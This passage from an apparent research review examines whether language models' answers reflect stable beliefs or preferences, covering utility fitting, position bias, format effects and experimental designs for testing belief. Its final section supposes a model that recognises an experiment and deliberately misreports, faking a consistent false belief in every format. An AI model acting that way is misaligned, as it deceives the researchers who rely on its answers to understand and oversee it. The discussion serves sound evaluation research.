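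Greater capability also reduces the effect of format, but less consistently. The clearest case is Llama 2, where the largest model had fewer mismatches than the smallest, largely because it was better at replying in the requested form. On decisions about delegation, GPT-OSS-120B shifted almost as much as GPT-OSS-20B, despite having six times as many parameters. Among the three GPT-5.6 models, which are from the same generation, Terra shifted by 30 points and the other two by 8.3. Opus and Sonnet shifted little. These differences do not follow size, so how developers train a model to handle requests for permission may matter more than its general ability.

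When a capable model knows a fact or has an explicit rule to apply, its answer usually stays the same when the format changes, so it is reasonable to treat the remaining variation as noise around a belief. On opinions and judgement calls, some models released in 2026 still vary so much that their answers in one format are a poor guide to their answers in another. GPT-OSS-20B's answers on delegation fit Converse's non-attitudes better than a belief obscured by noise.

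Format may still bias a model's answers even when the measured effect is small. By the formula above, a bias that moves an undecided model by 23 points moves a nearly certain one by about 1. A more capable model may therefore have the same bias towards a word or position as a weaker one, but stronger preferences that the bias rarely overturns. The format effect would then reappear on any question the model was unsure about.

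## Whether forced choices reveal preferences or create them

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred and allowed them to reply only "A" or "B". Each model made 20,000 choices among 200 films. GPT-5.4 picked critics' favourites over box-office hits without critical acclaim 87.8 per cent of the time. These questions have no right answer, and a model that has never watched a film might have no preference until a researcher makes it choose.

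There are three possible explanations for the choices. They may be unrelated to the films, because the model answers inconsistently or picks a letter regardless of which film it stands for. They may be stable but created by the question, so that the model ranks films consistently when forced to choose, but the ranking affects nothing else. Or they may reflect something that also affects the model's other behavior, such as which films it mentions unprompted.

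### From pairwise choices to a scale

Researchers often turn such choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Suppose a model picks *Tokyo Story* over *Jaws* two times in three, and *Jaws* over *Avatar* two times in three. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce both results and predict that the model will pick *Tokyo Story* over *Avatar* four times in five. If it does, one scale accounts for all three pairs. If it instead picks *Avatar* over *Tokyo Story* two times in three, its choices form a cycle. The best-fitting strengths are then equal, so the scale predicts an even split for every pair, although the model favors one film in each.

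An item's *utility* is the logarithm of its strength, and the difference between two utilities is the log-odds of choosing one item over the other. Multiplying every strength by ten doesn't change any prediction, so we can't tell from the strengths whether the model likes *Avatar*, only that it picks *Avatar* less often than the other two.

A Thurstonian model assumes that each item's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average $\mu$, with a spread $\sigma$, and that the higher utility wins each time:

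$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The function Φ turns the gap into a probability. When the two averages are equal, the result is .5. When they differ by 1 and the square root is also 1, it is .84.

Researchers test a fit by holding back some pairs and predicting the model's choice in each. Good predictions show that a single ranking summarizes the choices in that format, but they do not explain the ranking. For example, a model that always picked the alphabetically first title would fit perfectly and never produce a cycle.

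Training can also give a model a utility function directly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investment portfolios with a set degree of caution, by moving the probabilities of "A" and "B" towards target values. On new portfolios in the same format, a simple utility formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the model's log-odds, because the researchers had trained the model to answer that kind of question in that way.

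### Coherent choices as evidence of values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat a good fit between a utility function and a model's choices as evidence that the model has real values. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, usually sampled ten answers per prompt, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the results. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) fell below 1 per cent in the largest models.

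An alphabetical habit could not produce some of Mazeika and colleagues' evidence. As models became more capable, the utility of a gamble came closer to the expected utility of its possible outcomes, as decision theory requires. Probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue". That is good evidence against a habit tied to one letter or word, but every variation still forced a choice between two outcomes.

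Their most striking result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, they fitted a curve for each country $X$ that relates utility to the number of lives $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If the slope $a$ is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is $e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$. If $b_{\text{Japan}}$ exceeds $b_{\text{US}}$ by 0.23, this exchange rate is 10 when $a$ is 0.1, but only 1.26 when $a$ is 1. A slight lean towards one country can therefore produce an alarming exchange rate if the model hardly responds to the number of lives.

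### What a neutral option changes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o with and without the option of expressing no preference. The model again favoured the lives of people from some countries over others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries on a five-point scale that included that option. The study averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so it was not an exact replication. The paper concludes that such outputs are largely "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

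The neutral answers do not prove that the model has no preference. GPT-4o may have learned to reply "no preference" to any question that ranks people by nationality, in which case the format creates that answer too. A slight lean would explain both results, since it would decide the answer when the model has to choose and go unseen when a neutral reply is available. The lean could be stable, but forcing a choice would make it look much more important than it is.

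### A letter habit that looks like indifference

Researchers usually guard against position bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers, but the average can be misleading. A model that always answers "A" picks *Jaws* when *Jaws* comes first and *Avatar* when *Avatar* comes first. Its average is 50/50, the same as for a model that compares the two films and prefers neither.

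Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". They interpret this habit as a learned way to express indifference, because their utilities predicted held-out choices better after they averaged the answers over both orders of the options. But averaging should help whatever the cause, since a letter that the model picks regardless of the options carries no information about them.

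Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call the habit "position lock". They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, written in Korean, and collected 40 one-letter replies from each model to each dilemma, half with the options in one order and half with them reversed. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 replied "B" all 40 times. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the order changed and chose the same side 93 per cent of the time.

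Won and colleagues measure how firmly a model takes sides by averaging $2\,|P - 0.5|$ over the dilemmas, where $P$ is the share of replies that favour one side. This average is 0 for even splits and 1 for a model that always chooses the same side. They count a dilemma as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders. The table gives both measures for the three models that seemed least committed.

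| Model | Access | Locked dilemmas | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Subscription tool | 61% | .34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct connection | 39% | .66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Direct, reasoning on | 22% | .64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Subscription tool | 50% | .48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct connection | 28% | .79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct, reasoning on | 17% | .67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Agent software | 100% | .06 |
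| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Direct, reasoning on | 22% | .63 |

A model that chose every reply by coin toss would appear locked on about 34 per cent of the dilemmas. The highest figures for Opus and DeepSeek are clearly above that, but Sonnet's 50 per cent is not.

DeepSeek took clear sides when it could reason. If its fixed letter had expressed indifference, it should have stayed near an even split. Reasoning may have uncovered a preference that one-letter replies hid, or it may have created one. Won and colleagues do not treat any of these readings as a model's true values. Reasoning is only part of the explanation, because Opus became firmer when the researchers switched from the subscription tool to a direct connection, with reasoning off in both cases. Even at the highest reasoning setting, Opus reasoned on only 17.6 per cent of the prompts.

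The means of access also affected whether Opus made a choice. It refused 74 of 720 requests over the direct connection, in some cases on the grounds that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. It never refused through the subscription tool. In a further test, the refusals over the direct connection stopped when the researchers added general instructions for an AI agent. Some of the recorded preferences therefore exist only because other instructions made the model comply.

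Buchanan and Foster's results fit the indifference explanation better. They had 12 models choose between portfolios described by expected return and risk. When the two portfolios were identical, nine models each chose one letter at least 95 per cent of the time on average. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it every time. Buchanan and Foster conclude that position bias emerges among nearly identical options.

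They averaged the two orders before scoring the unequal portfolios, so the perfect scores alone do not show that the model had stopped favouring one letter. A constant bias towards one letter would still produce this pattern, because it determines the choice only when the utilities are close.

The same habit can therefore have different causes. When two portfolios are identical, a model has no reason to prefer either, so indifference is the natural explanation. A dilemma about values is harder to assess, and a model that must answer with one letter may not have assessed it.

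### Several rankings instead of one

A single scale may be the wrong way to summarize a model's choices, even when they do not depend on answer letters. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In a task based on the Moral Machine experiment, the models decided which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B made choices that no single ranking can produce: it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

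Chawla and colleagues also tested a stricter rule. Suppose the choices come from a single scale with the same kind of noise for every item. If X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X should beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more than sampling error could explain. They still broke it when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

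This is compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model that picks X over Y and Y over Z 90 per cent of the time, but X over Z only 60 per cent of the time, breaks the rule without producing a cycle. The ranking X, Y, Z still predicts the model's more frequent choice in every pair, and Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy only on those choices. Their Thurstonian model can also fit some such violations because it gives each outcome its own spread.

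Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each consistent in itself. In the film example, suppose that it uses one of these three at random each time:

1. *Tokyo Story*, *Jaws*, *Avatar*
2. *Jaws*, *Avatar*, *Tokyo Story*
3. *Avatar*, *Tokyo Story*, *Jaws*

*Tokyo Story* then beats *Jaws* two times in three, *Jaws* beats *Avatar* two times in three, and *Avatar* beats *Tokyo Story* two times in three. This is the cycle that the Bradley–Terry model could represent only as three even splits. Elections can produce the same kind of cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

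In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted held-back choices at least as well as a model with a single ranking. The number of rankings it needed varied. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the moral dilemmas and about three for jokes.

But a model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, it placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors affecting several items together could look like a mixture of rankings, and that they have not confirmed the rankings by any independent method.

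### Preferences that people construct

People can also form preferences when asked about them. In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, such as a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $90. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win, but asked a higher price to sell the one with the larger prize. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose and to the amount when they set a price. The reversals go mostly in one direction, so the answers are not random. But no single preference between the bets explains both answers, and Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences when they have to state them.

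Khan and colleagues found a similar effect when models rated job applicants' cover letters. The letters came in pairs with contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. On three of the six cultural dimensions, the models' preferences differed significantly depending on whether they rated the two letters against each other or separately.

The other options on a list can also affect a model's choice. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. This should not affect the choice between the original two, but it changed the odds between them in every model. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from .920 for Llama 3.1 8B to .122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of .122 corresponds to roughly a fifteenfold change in the odds.

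A model's rankings can change with the question even when the question didn't create its preferences. Jee and Shaw got different rankings when they asked which film a model would recommend to a general audience instead of which it preferred, but a film critic could also sensibly prefer *Tokyo Story* and recommend *Jaws* to that audience.

Like other format effects, constructing a preference seems to matter most when no option is clearly better. The comparison with people is limited because they can remember a choice they constructed and act on it later. A model normally starts its next conversation with no record of the choice, so a preference it constructs in one conversation is less likely to affect anything else.

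### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A preference that exists outside forced choices should also affect what a model does when nobody asks it to choose. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards testing this with free-text questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The preferences partly carried over from lettered answers to free text, but the models still had to choose.

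Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. All 28 fits predicted held-out choices with accuracy above .85, averaging .944. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

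The researchers created 8,400 pairs of prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. AI judges compared the two resulting pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes. They preferred the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

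When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to do well because the competition was important, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have written better and the judges could tell when they did. The improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Promising to fund something harmful made the writing worse than promising nothing, so the models did not ignore the consequences. But the researchers chose these harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, rather than taking them from each model's own ranking.

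This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities do not act as incentives for these tasks, but weaker evidence that they have no influence on anything. Developers train models to do good work whoever benefits, much as a conscientious translator works equally hard for clients she likes and clients she doesn't. Preferences might matter more when a model decides what to recommend or whether to help. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

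*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a similar gap using rating scales instead of pairwise choices. Contreras asked 25 models to rate descriptions of their own habits, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers, and repeated each of the 300 questions 30 times. The answers gave each model a highly stable profile on five traits. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies for the same traits. The average correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings was .09. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at .40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

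For caution, the correlation was −.14, although the human raters and a panel of AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than the average model, while people rated it slightly more cautious than average. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves consistently without making their behaviour match the description. If so, the self-descriptions are stable because the models have learned how to answer such questions, and checking their accuracy requires observing the models' other replies.

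## Experiments that would separate beliefs from answer formats

Suppose a model consistently answers "no" to the Sydney question. A researcher then gives it a booking tool and a client who visits only capital cities, and lets it decide whether to book a trip to Sydney. The four views make different predictions about what the model will do.

| View | Prediction for the new format | Contrary result |
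|---|---|---|
| A preference measures only the chosen wordings | Answers agree only where the formats share words, letters or positions | Answers agree when the formats share none of these |
| A belief is whatever best predicts behaviour | If the model has the belief, a degree of belief estimated from other formats predicts the booking | The estimate predicts bookings no better than chance |
| A belief is an internal state | If the model has the belief, one internal state influences both replies, though other influences may hide it | Changing the state that controls one reply leaves the other reply as it was |
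| A belief requires commitment to what the answer means | If the model has the belief, it treats conflicting replies as a mistake and corrects one | It lets both replies stand, or withdraws one and keeps acting on it |

If a model gave the same answers in formats that have nothing in common, that would refute the broad version of the narrow view, but not the version that Zhang and colleagues defend. The other three views are theories of what belief is, so a contrary result would count against the claim that the tested model has a particular belief, not against the theory.

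### Comparing content with method

Whether an answer measures a belief is a question of *construct validity*, which *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines as accumulated evidence for reading a score as a sign of some theoretical property, such as anxiety or intelligence. Consistent scores alone don't establish construct validity. In Lin's example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water shows its maximum reading every time, which reveals little about how hot the water is.

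Psychologists have a standard design for this problem, from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ. But questionnaires about unrelated traits may also agree, for instance because some people tick high numbers whatever the question. Measures of one trait by different methods should therefore agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method.

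Psychologists usually calculate these correlations over people. With a single language model, a researcher can calculate them over a list of cases instead. The list could be 200 cities, with 50 in each combination of capital or non-capital and coastal or inland, so that being a capital doesn't predict being coastal. The researcher would ask both questions about every city in six formats: yes/no, lettered options, a rating, a numerical probability, free text and a booking. In the booking format, the prompt describes a client who visits only capitals or only coastal cities, and the model either books the trip or declines it. Ten replies to each prompt would give 24,000 replies before any controls.

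The table gives invented correlations for two models.

| Answers compared | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, different formats | .70 | .25 |
| Different questions, same format | .15 | .60 |
| Different questions, different formats | .05 | .05 |

Model P's answers depend mostly on the question, while Model Q's depend mostly on the format. For example, Model Q might give a high rating to any statement about certain cities but show no such tendency in free text. A researcher who asked only one question in one format could not tell the two models apart.

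Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, found a problem of this kind when models rated their own moods. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, then asked each model to rate the same four states from 0 to 9. If a rating measures its own state, it should follow that state's probe more closely than the others. It did so in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, when picking a probe at random would succeed in about 8. (A finer comparison did show a slight advantage for the right probe.)

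The methods also have to be different enough. Contreras built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for 25 models by comparing a new questionnaire with an established personality test. Both rely on a model's ratings of itself, so their results could agree just because the model tends to use the rating scale in a certain way.

A model that answers correctly in every format will show high correlations between formats, even if it learned a separate route to the right answer for each one. Mistakes are more informative, because a model that believes Istanbul is a capital should both pick "capital" for it from a list and book it for a client who visits only capitals. The researcher should therefore repeat the comparison among non-capitals alone, where the true answer never varies, and include enough obscure cities for the model to get some wrong.

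### Why repetition cannot replace new formats

A simple statistical model separates the influences on each reply:

response = overall mean + question effect + format effect + question-by-format effect + error

The response is a number for how strongly a reply affirms a statement, modelled as the sum of a question effect, a format effect, a question-by-format effect and error. For yes/no answers and bookings, the same sum can give the log-odds of an affirmative reply. The question effect is how much more strongly the model affirms one statement than another in every format. The format effect raises or lowers all the answers in a format together, as acquiescence (a tendency to agree) can. The question-by-format effect is specific to one combination of question and format, such as when a rating scale makes the model more favourable to Istanbul and less favourable to Sydney. Error is the variation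 between replies to an identical prompt.

Suppose the variances are 4 for the question effect, 3 for the question-by-format effect and 2 for error. The format effect moves every question by the same amount, so it drops out when we compare questions that all appear in the same formats. Averaging ten replies in one format cuts the error variance to 0.2. The question and question-by-format effects stay the same on every repeat, so someone who only repeats the prompt will count both as signal:

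$$\frac{4+3}{4+3+0.2} = .97$$

The answers look 97 per cent reliable. But only the question effect carries over to other formats, and its share of the variance is 4/7.2, or 56 per cent. With $n_f$ formats and $n_r$ replies in each, the share that generalises is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{Q}}{\sigma^2_{Q} + \sigma^2_{QF}/n_f + \sigma^2_{e}/(n_f n_r)}$$

where the three variances are those of the question effect, the question-by-format effect and the error.

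| Formats | Replies per format | Total replies per question | Share that generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 56% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 57% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 76% |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 83% |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 90% |

Repeating a question in one format cannot replace varying the format. Even an unlimited number of replies in one format would not raise the share above 4/7, and one reply in each of four formats gives a higher share than a hundred replies in a single format.

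The format effect matters again when the researcher wants to know whether the model believes Sydney is a capital at all, not just whether it is more confident about Canberra. If the format effect has a variance of 1, the figure for four formats with ten replies each falls from 83 to 79 per cent.

This kind of analysis belongs to generalizability theory, which language testers have long used to study human examiners. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to simulated AI ratings of requests written by learners of English. Agreement between repeated ratings from the same model and prompt was .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect. When Kishore allowed for other models and prompts that a researcher might reasonably have chosen, the figure for a single rating was .74. Repeating the rating five times raised it only to .78, while using four ratings from two models and two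 prompts raised it to .88. Kishore set the variances in advance, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not evidence about real models.

Real variances may be much smaller than those in the example. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much the wording of the prompt adds to the uncertainty of a benchmark score. It added less than 0.5 per cent on a safety benchmark, where the choice of judge model mattered far more, and all the effects of wording together added 2.7 per cent on MMLU. However, Messing varied the wording but kept the answer format constant, because a new format may change what the test measures. A researcher should therefore estimate the format variances in a small pilot and apply the result only to formats like those in the pilot. For example, a pilot that used four kinds of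 multiple-choice list would not support a conclusion about bookings.

### Answer codes and negated questions

The lettered format should use arbitrary codes, such as K for "capital" and M for "not a capital", and reverse their meanings in half of the prompts, so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for a preference for one answer. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) gives a key to the codes with every question and translates the letter probabilities back into meanings before combining them. It also keeps the results for each key separate, because a model that always chose the same letter would look indifferent if the results were averaged. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) reverses the labels X and Y in the same way to check that a model's judgements of correctness are not just a habit of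 agreeing.

The closest existing experiment to this design is by Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, who collected 1.35 million replies from ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas. Huang's method compares two versions of a question. Let $p_+$ be the share of replies that endorse a course of action when "yes" endorses it, and $p_-$ the share when "no" does. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

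where $z$ estimates the model's view of the action and $b$ is the pull of the word "yes". Both run from −1 to 1. A model that endorses the action 90 per cent of the time when "yes" endorses it, and 50 per cent of the time when "no" does, has a $z$ of .4 and a $b$ of .4. It favours the action, and it also favours saying yes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, had a bias of −.91 in the usual comparison between opposite questions. Huang traced −.70 of this to the word "no" and −.21 to the position of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of only −.08 and would have passed an ordinary check. But when Huang used neutral labels and varied the question, the labels and their order independently, Luna had a pull of .42 towards the affirmative option, both when asked whether it approved of the action and when asked whether it opposed it. Yes/no questions cannot isolate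 this pull because "yes" is always the affirmative option.

Reversing the codes does not remove such a pull, so the design also needs negated statements. Half of the prompts should state that a city is a capital, and half that it is not. A model that knows about Istanbul will reject "Istanbul is a capital" and accept "Istanbul is not a capital", while a model that tends to affirm will accept both. The negation has to be in a statement that the model judges true or false, because a "yes" to a question such as "Isn't Istanbul the capital?" could mean that it is or that it isn't. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which compares models' answers across languages, warns against scoring the first word of a reply to a negative question as a judgement.

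Huang's results also support including cities that the model is unsure about. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no bias on average, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. Huang attributed the low average to two large, opposing biases that the model's firm views mostly hid.

### Declining and answering freely

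Half of the lists of options should include "I cannot tell", to check whether forcing a choice created the answer. If the model has degrees of belief, it should pick this option for the cities where its stated probability is near 50 per cent and its forced answers are inconsistent. If it instead calls a town a capital every time it has to choose, but picks "I cannot tell" when that option is available, the forced choice exaggerated whatever preference it had.

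How often a model declines to answer is itself a result. Slocum and colleagues asked about events that took place after a model's training data ended. The original model declined to answer about half the time, while models trained on a false account of the events declined about 20 per cent of the time. The study's belief scores cover only the replies that gave an answer, so the scores don't reflect this effect of the training.

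Asking for free text removes the printed answers, so choosing from the same words or letters cannot explain any agreement with the other formats. Whoever classifies the replies should not see the correct answer or the model's replies in other formats. In Huang's experiment, judge models from two families classified 23,035 free-text decisions. Both found a clear decision in 97.5 per cent of the replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The free-text decisions correlated with the models' ratings at a median of .87, and equally well with yes/no answers after Huang balanced out the biases.

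This is good evidence that recent models have a judgement about a familiar dilemma and that several formats can measure it. The city design could give stronger evidence, because Huang studied only one kind of judgement and had nothing like the question about the coast to compare it with.

Judges that agree may also share a mistake. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, the opening word of a reply sometimes conflicted with the main judge's reading of the whole sentence, and in those cases stronger judge models agreed with the opening word about half the time. People should therefore check a sample of the classifications, especially the doubtful ones. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that forcing a structured answer out of finished text elicits a new answer instead of reading the old one, which is a problem for the simpler method of having the model convert its own paragraph into a letter.

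### Unseen formats and separate conversations

A researcher who has already seen the answers in every format can usually find a formula that fits them, so the researcher should estimate the model's degree of belief about each city from five formats and record a prediction for the sixth before collecting its replies. Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions in new framings, but the models only had to state those decisions. A harder test would be to predict bookings that the model has to make. The client could ask for a trip only if the city is at least 80 per cent likely to be a capital, so that the researcher can't adjust the threshold afterwards to fit the bookings.

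The prediction should also be more accurate than a statistical prediction based only on each city's size and fame. Models may tend to treat famous cities as capitals in every format, which could make the formats agree even if the models have no belief about a particular city.

Each booking should take place in a new conversation, because a model that can reread its earlier answer can act to match it. Lin notes that when a superficial feature of the prompt determines a model's first reply, the consistency that follows is a property of the conversation, not evidence of an underlying trait. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, separated statements from actions in Regent Chess, a variant in which players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. On every turn, Joshi asked for a move and, in a separate request, for the probability that each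 of several enemy pieces held royal status. Joshi could check whether the moves fitted the stated probabilities.

To test for commitment, the researcher has to show the model its separate replies together. Suppose the model wrote in one conversation that Istanbul is not a capital, and in another booked Istanbul for the client. The researcher can ask which reply it stands by, and then ask for something that depends on the answer, such as the address of an embassy. If the model withdraws the booking but sends the client to an embassy in Istanbul, it has not applied the correction consistently.

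### Implanted facts and internal changes

Agreement in a held-out format could still come from separate habits, because the same fact may have appeared in many formats in the training data. For example, quiz sites contain lettered questions about capitals, and travel sites sell flights to them. Researchers can rule this out by implanting a fact themselves. They could invent a country with two large cities, then train two copies of the model on articles that name a different city as the capital for each copy. None of the articles would include lettered options, ratings or bookings. The two copies should have much the same format biases, so if they give opposite answers in all six formats, the difference must come from the articles.

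Having two copies also avoids a problem that Slocum and colleagues encountered. They had picked surprising real events and written false news stories in which the events never happened, so the original model already found some of the false stories more plausible before any training. Training can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models they had trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real places and companies from invented ones. Questions about unrelated real cities would show whether the training had done this kind of damage.

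To test the representationalist view, researchers have to change an internal state in one format and see whether replies in other formats change too. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, did this for willingness to take risks in four small open models. They made steering vectors in several ways and added each one while a model answered two questionnaires and while it played two games of chance.

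Vectors made from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed game play in none of 40. Vectors made from a model's own choices in a game changed its play in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. Only 7 per cent of their effect carried over to the other game. Vectors made from direct instructions to take or avoid risks changed both questionnaire answers and play, but only 32 per cent of the effect on play remained after the researchers removed simple cues, such as a leaning towards larger quantities.

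These results show that a model's statements and actions can have separate internal causes even when both seem to concern the same thing. They do not show the same for beliefs, because risk-taking is a disposition rather than a belief.

In the city experiment, researchers could make the same internal change in every format. Each prompt would begin with the same words, such as "Consider the city of Istanbul", followed by the instructions for answering. The activations for "Istanbul" would then be identical in all six formats, because later tokens cannot affect them. The researchers would look for a change to those activations that turns "not a capital" into "capital" under both letter codes, then test whether it also alters the ratings and the bookings. Random changes of the same size should not have the same effect, and the chosen change should not affect answers about the coast.

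Intervening on the activations before the answer instructions also avoids a problem Martorell and Bianchi found. A request for a rating shifted the probed mood by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the next ordinary message in the conversation, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. The ratings followed the state after the question far more closely than the state before it, so a probe applied only when the model answers may measure a state the question has changed.

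### Formats that a model cannot complete

A model may often fail to give usable answers in the format that is best in theory. In Regent Chess, Joshi wanted to know which enemy piece a model took to be royal. Asking for a probability for every surviving piece would have been ideal, because a valid reply could not leave out the royal piece. But with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only 24.6 per cent of such replies were usable in the opening part of the game, compared with 90.4 per cent when the model named a few likely pieces and gave one probability for all the rest. Nearly all the failures listed a piece that was no longer on the board or omitted one that was.

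Joshi then supplied the list of surviving pieces and had the model return a probability for each in order. More replies were usable, but in the three positions that could test the effect of order, reordering the list changed the probabilities 2 to 15 times as much as repeating the same prompt did. Having the model write each piece's name beside its probability also produced more usable replies than the short list had, but reordering still shifted about 18 per cent of the probability between pieces. Joshi went back to the short list. A different model might manage the full list, but this model's answers to it, though more often usable, would have been a worse measure of its beliefs.

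Researchers should pilot every format and report how many replies in each are unreadable, because discarding those replies can distort comparisons between models. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 of a model's replies were readable. In the Werewolf games, this left every case for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. If Llama's unreadable replies came mostly from cases it handled poorly, the remaining answers would make it look more coherent than it is.

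The prompts for different formats should also run in mixed order over the same period. Joshi tested the same named model twice in one day, and the measured quality of its beliefs changed considerably after the test software and settings were rebuilt. If all the ratings came before such a change and all the bookings after it, its effect would look like an effect of format.

### What the experiments could not exclude

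A bias that affects every format equally will look like an effect of content. Kishore built one into the simulated ratings by making the AI raters, but not the human ones, favour longer texts. The AI raters still agreed with each other and with the human raters, and the bias increased the apparent reliability because the calculation counted it as a real difference between the texts. Kishore found it only by testing directly for an effect of length. Similarly, if a model plays a badly informed tourist in every conversation about the cities, its answers may agree in all six formats, and researchers would have to suspect the role before they could test for it.

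Training can also teach the consistency that the experiments look for. Sutradhar and Roger trained a small model to treat any statement in a special part of the prompt as true. They also rewarded it for acting on the statement without mentioning its source, the same behavior they used to measure belief. The model's scores rose on other kinds of question too, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against the measure makes it harder to trust. The model still gave up its claims more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact. A developer who trained a model to give matching answers in all six formats would weaken the city experiment in the same way. Only formats not used in training would then be informative, and these become harder to find as developers train on more kinds of task.

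Deliberate misreporting is even harder to rule out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* warns that training may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. A model that recognised the experiment could go further and answer, rate and book as if Istanbul were the capital, so its behaviour in every format would fit a sincere false belief. Researchers might detect the pretence from internal evidence if they already knew how the model represents facts it accepts, but they would have to learn that from cases where they could trust its answers.

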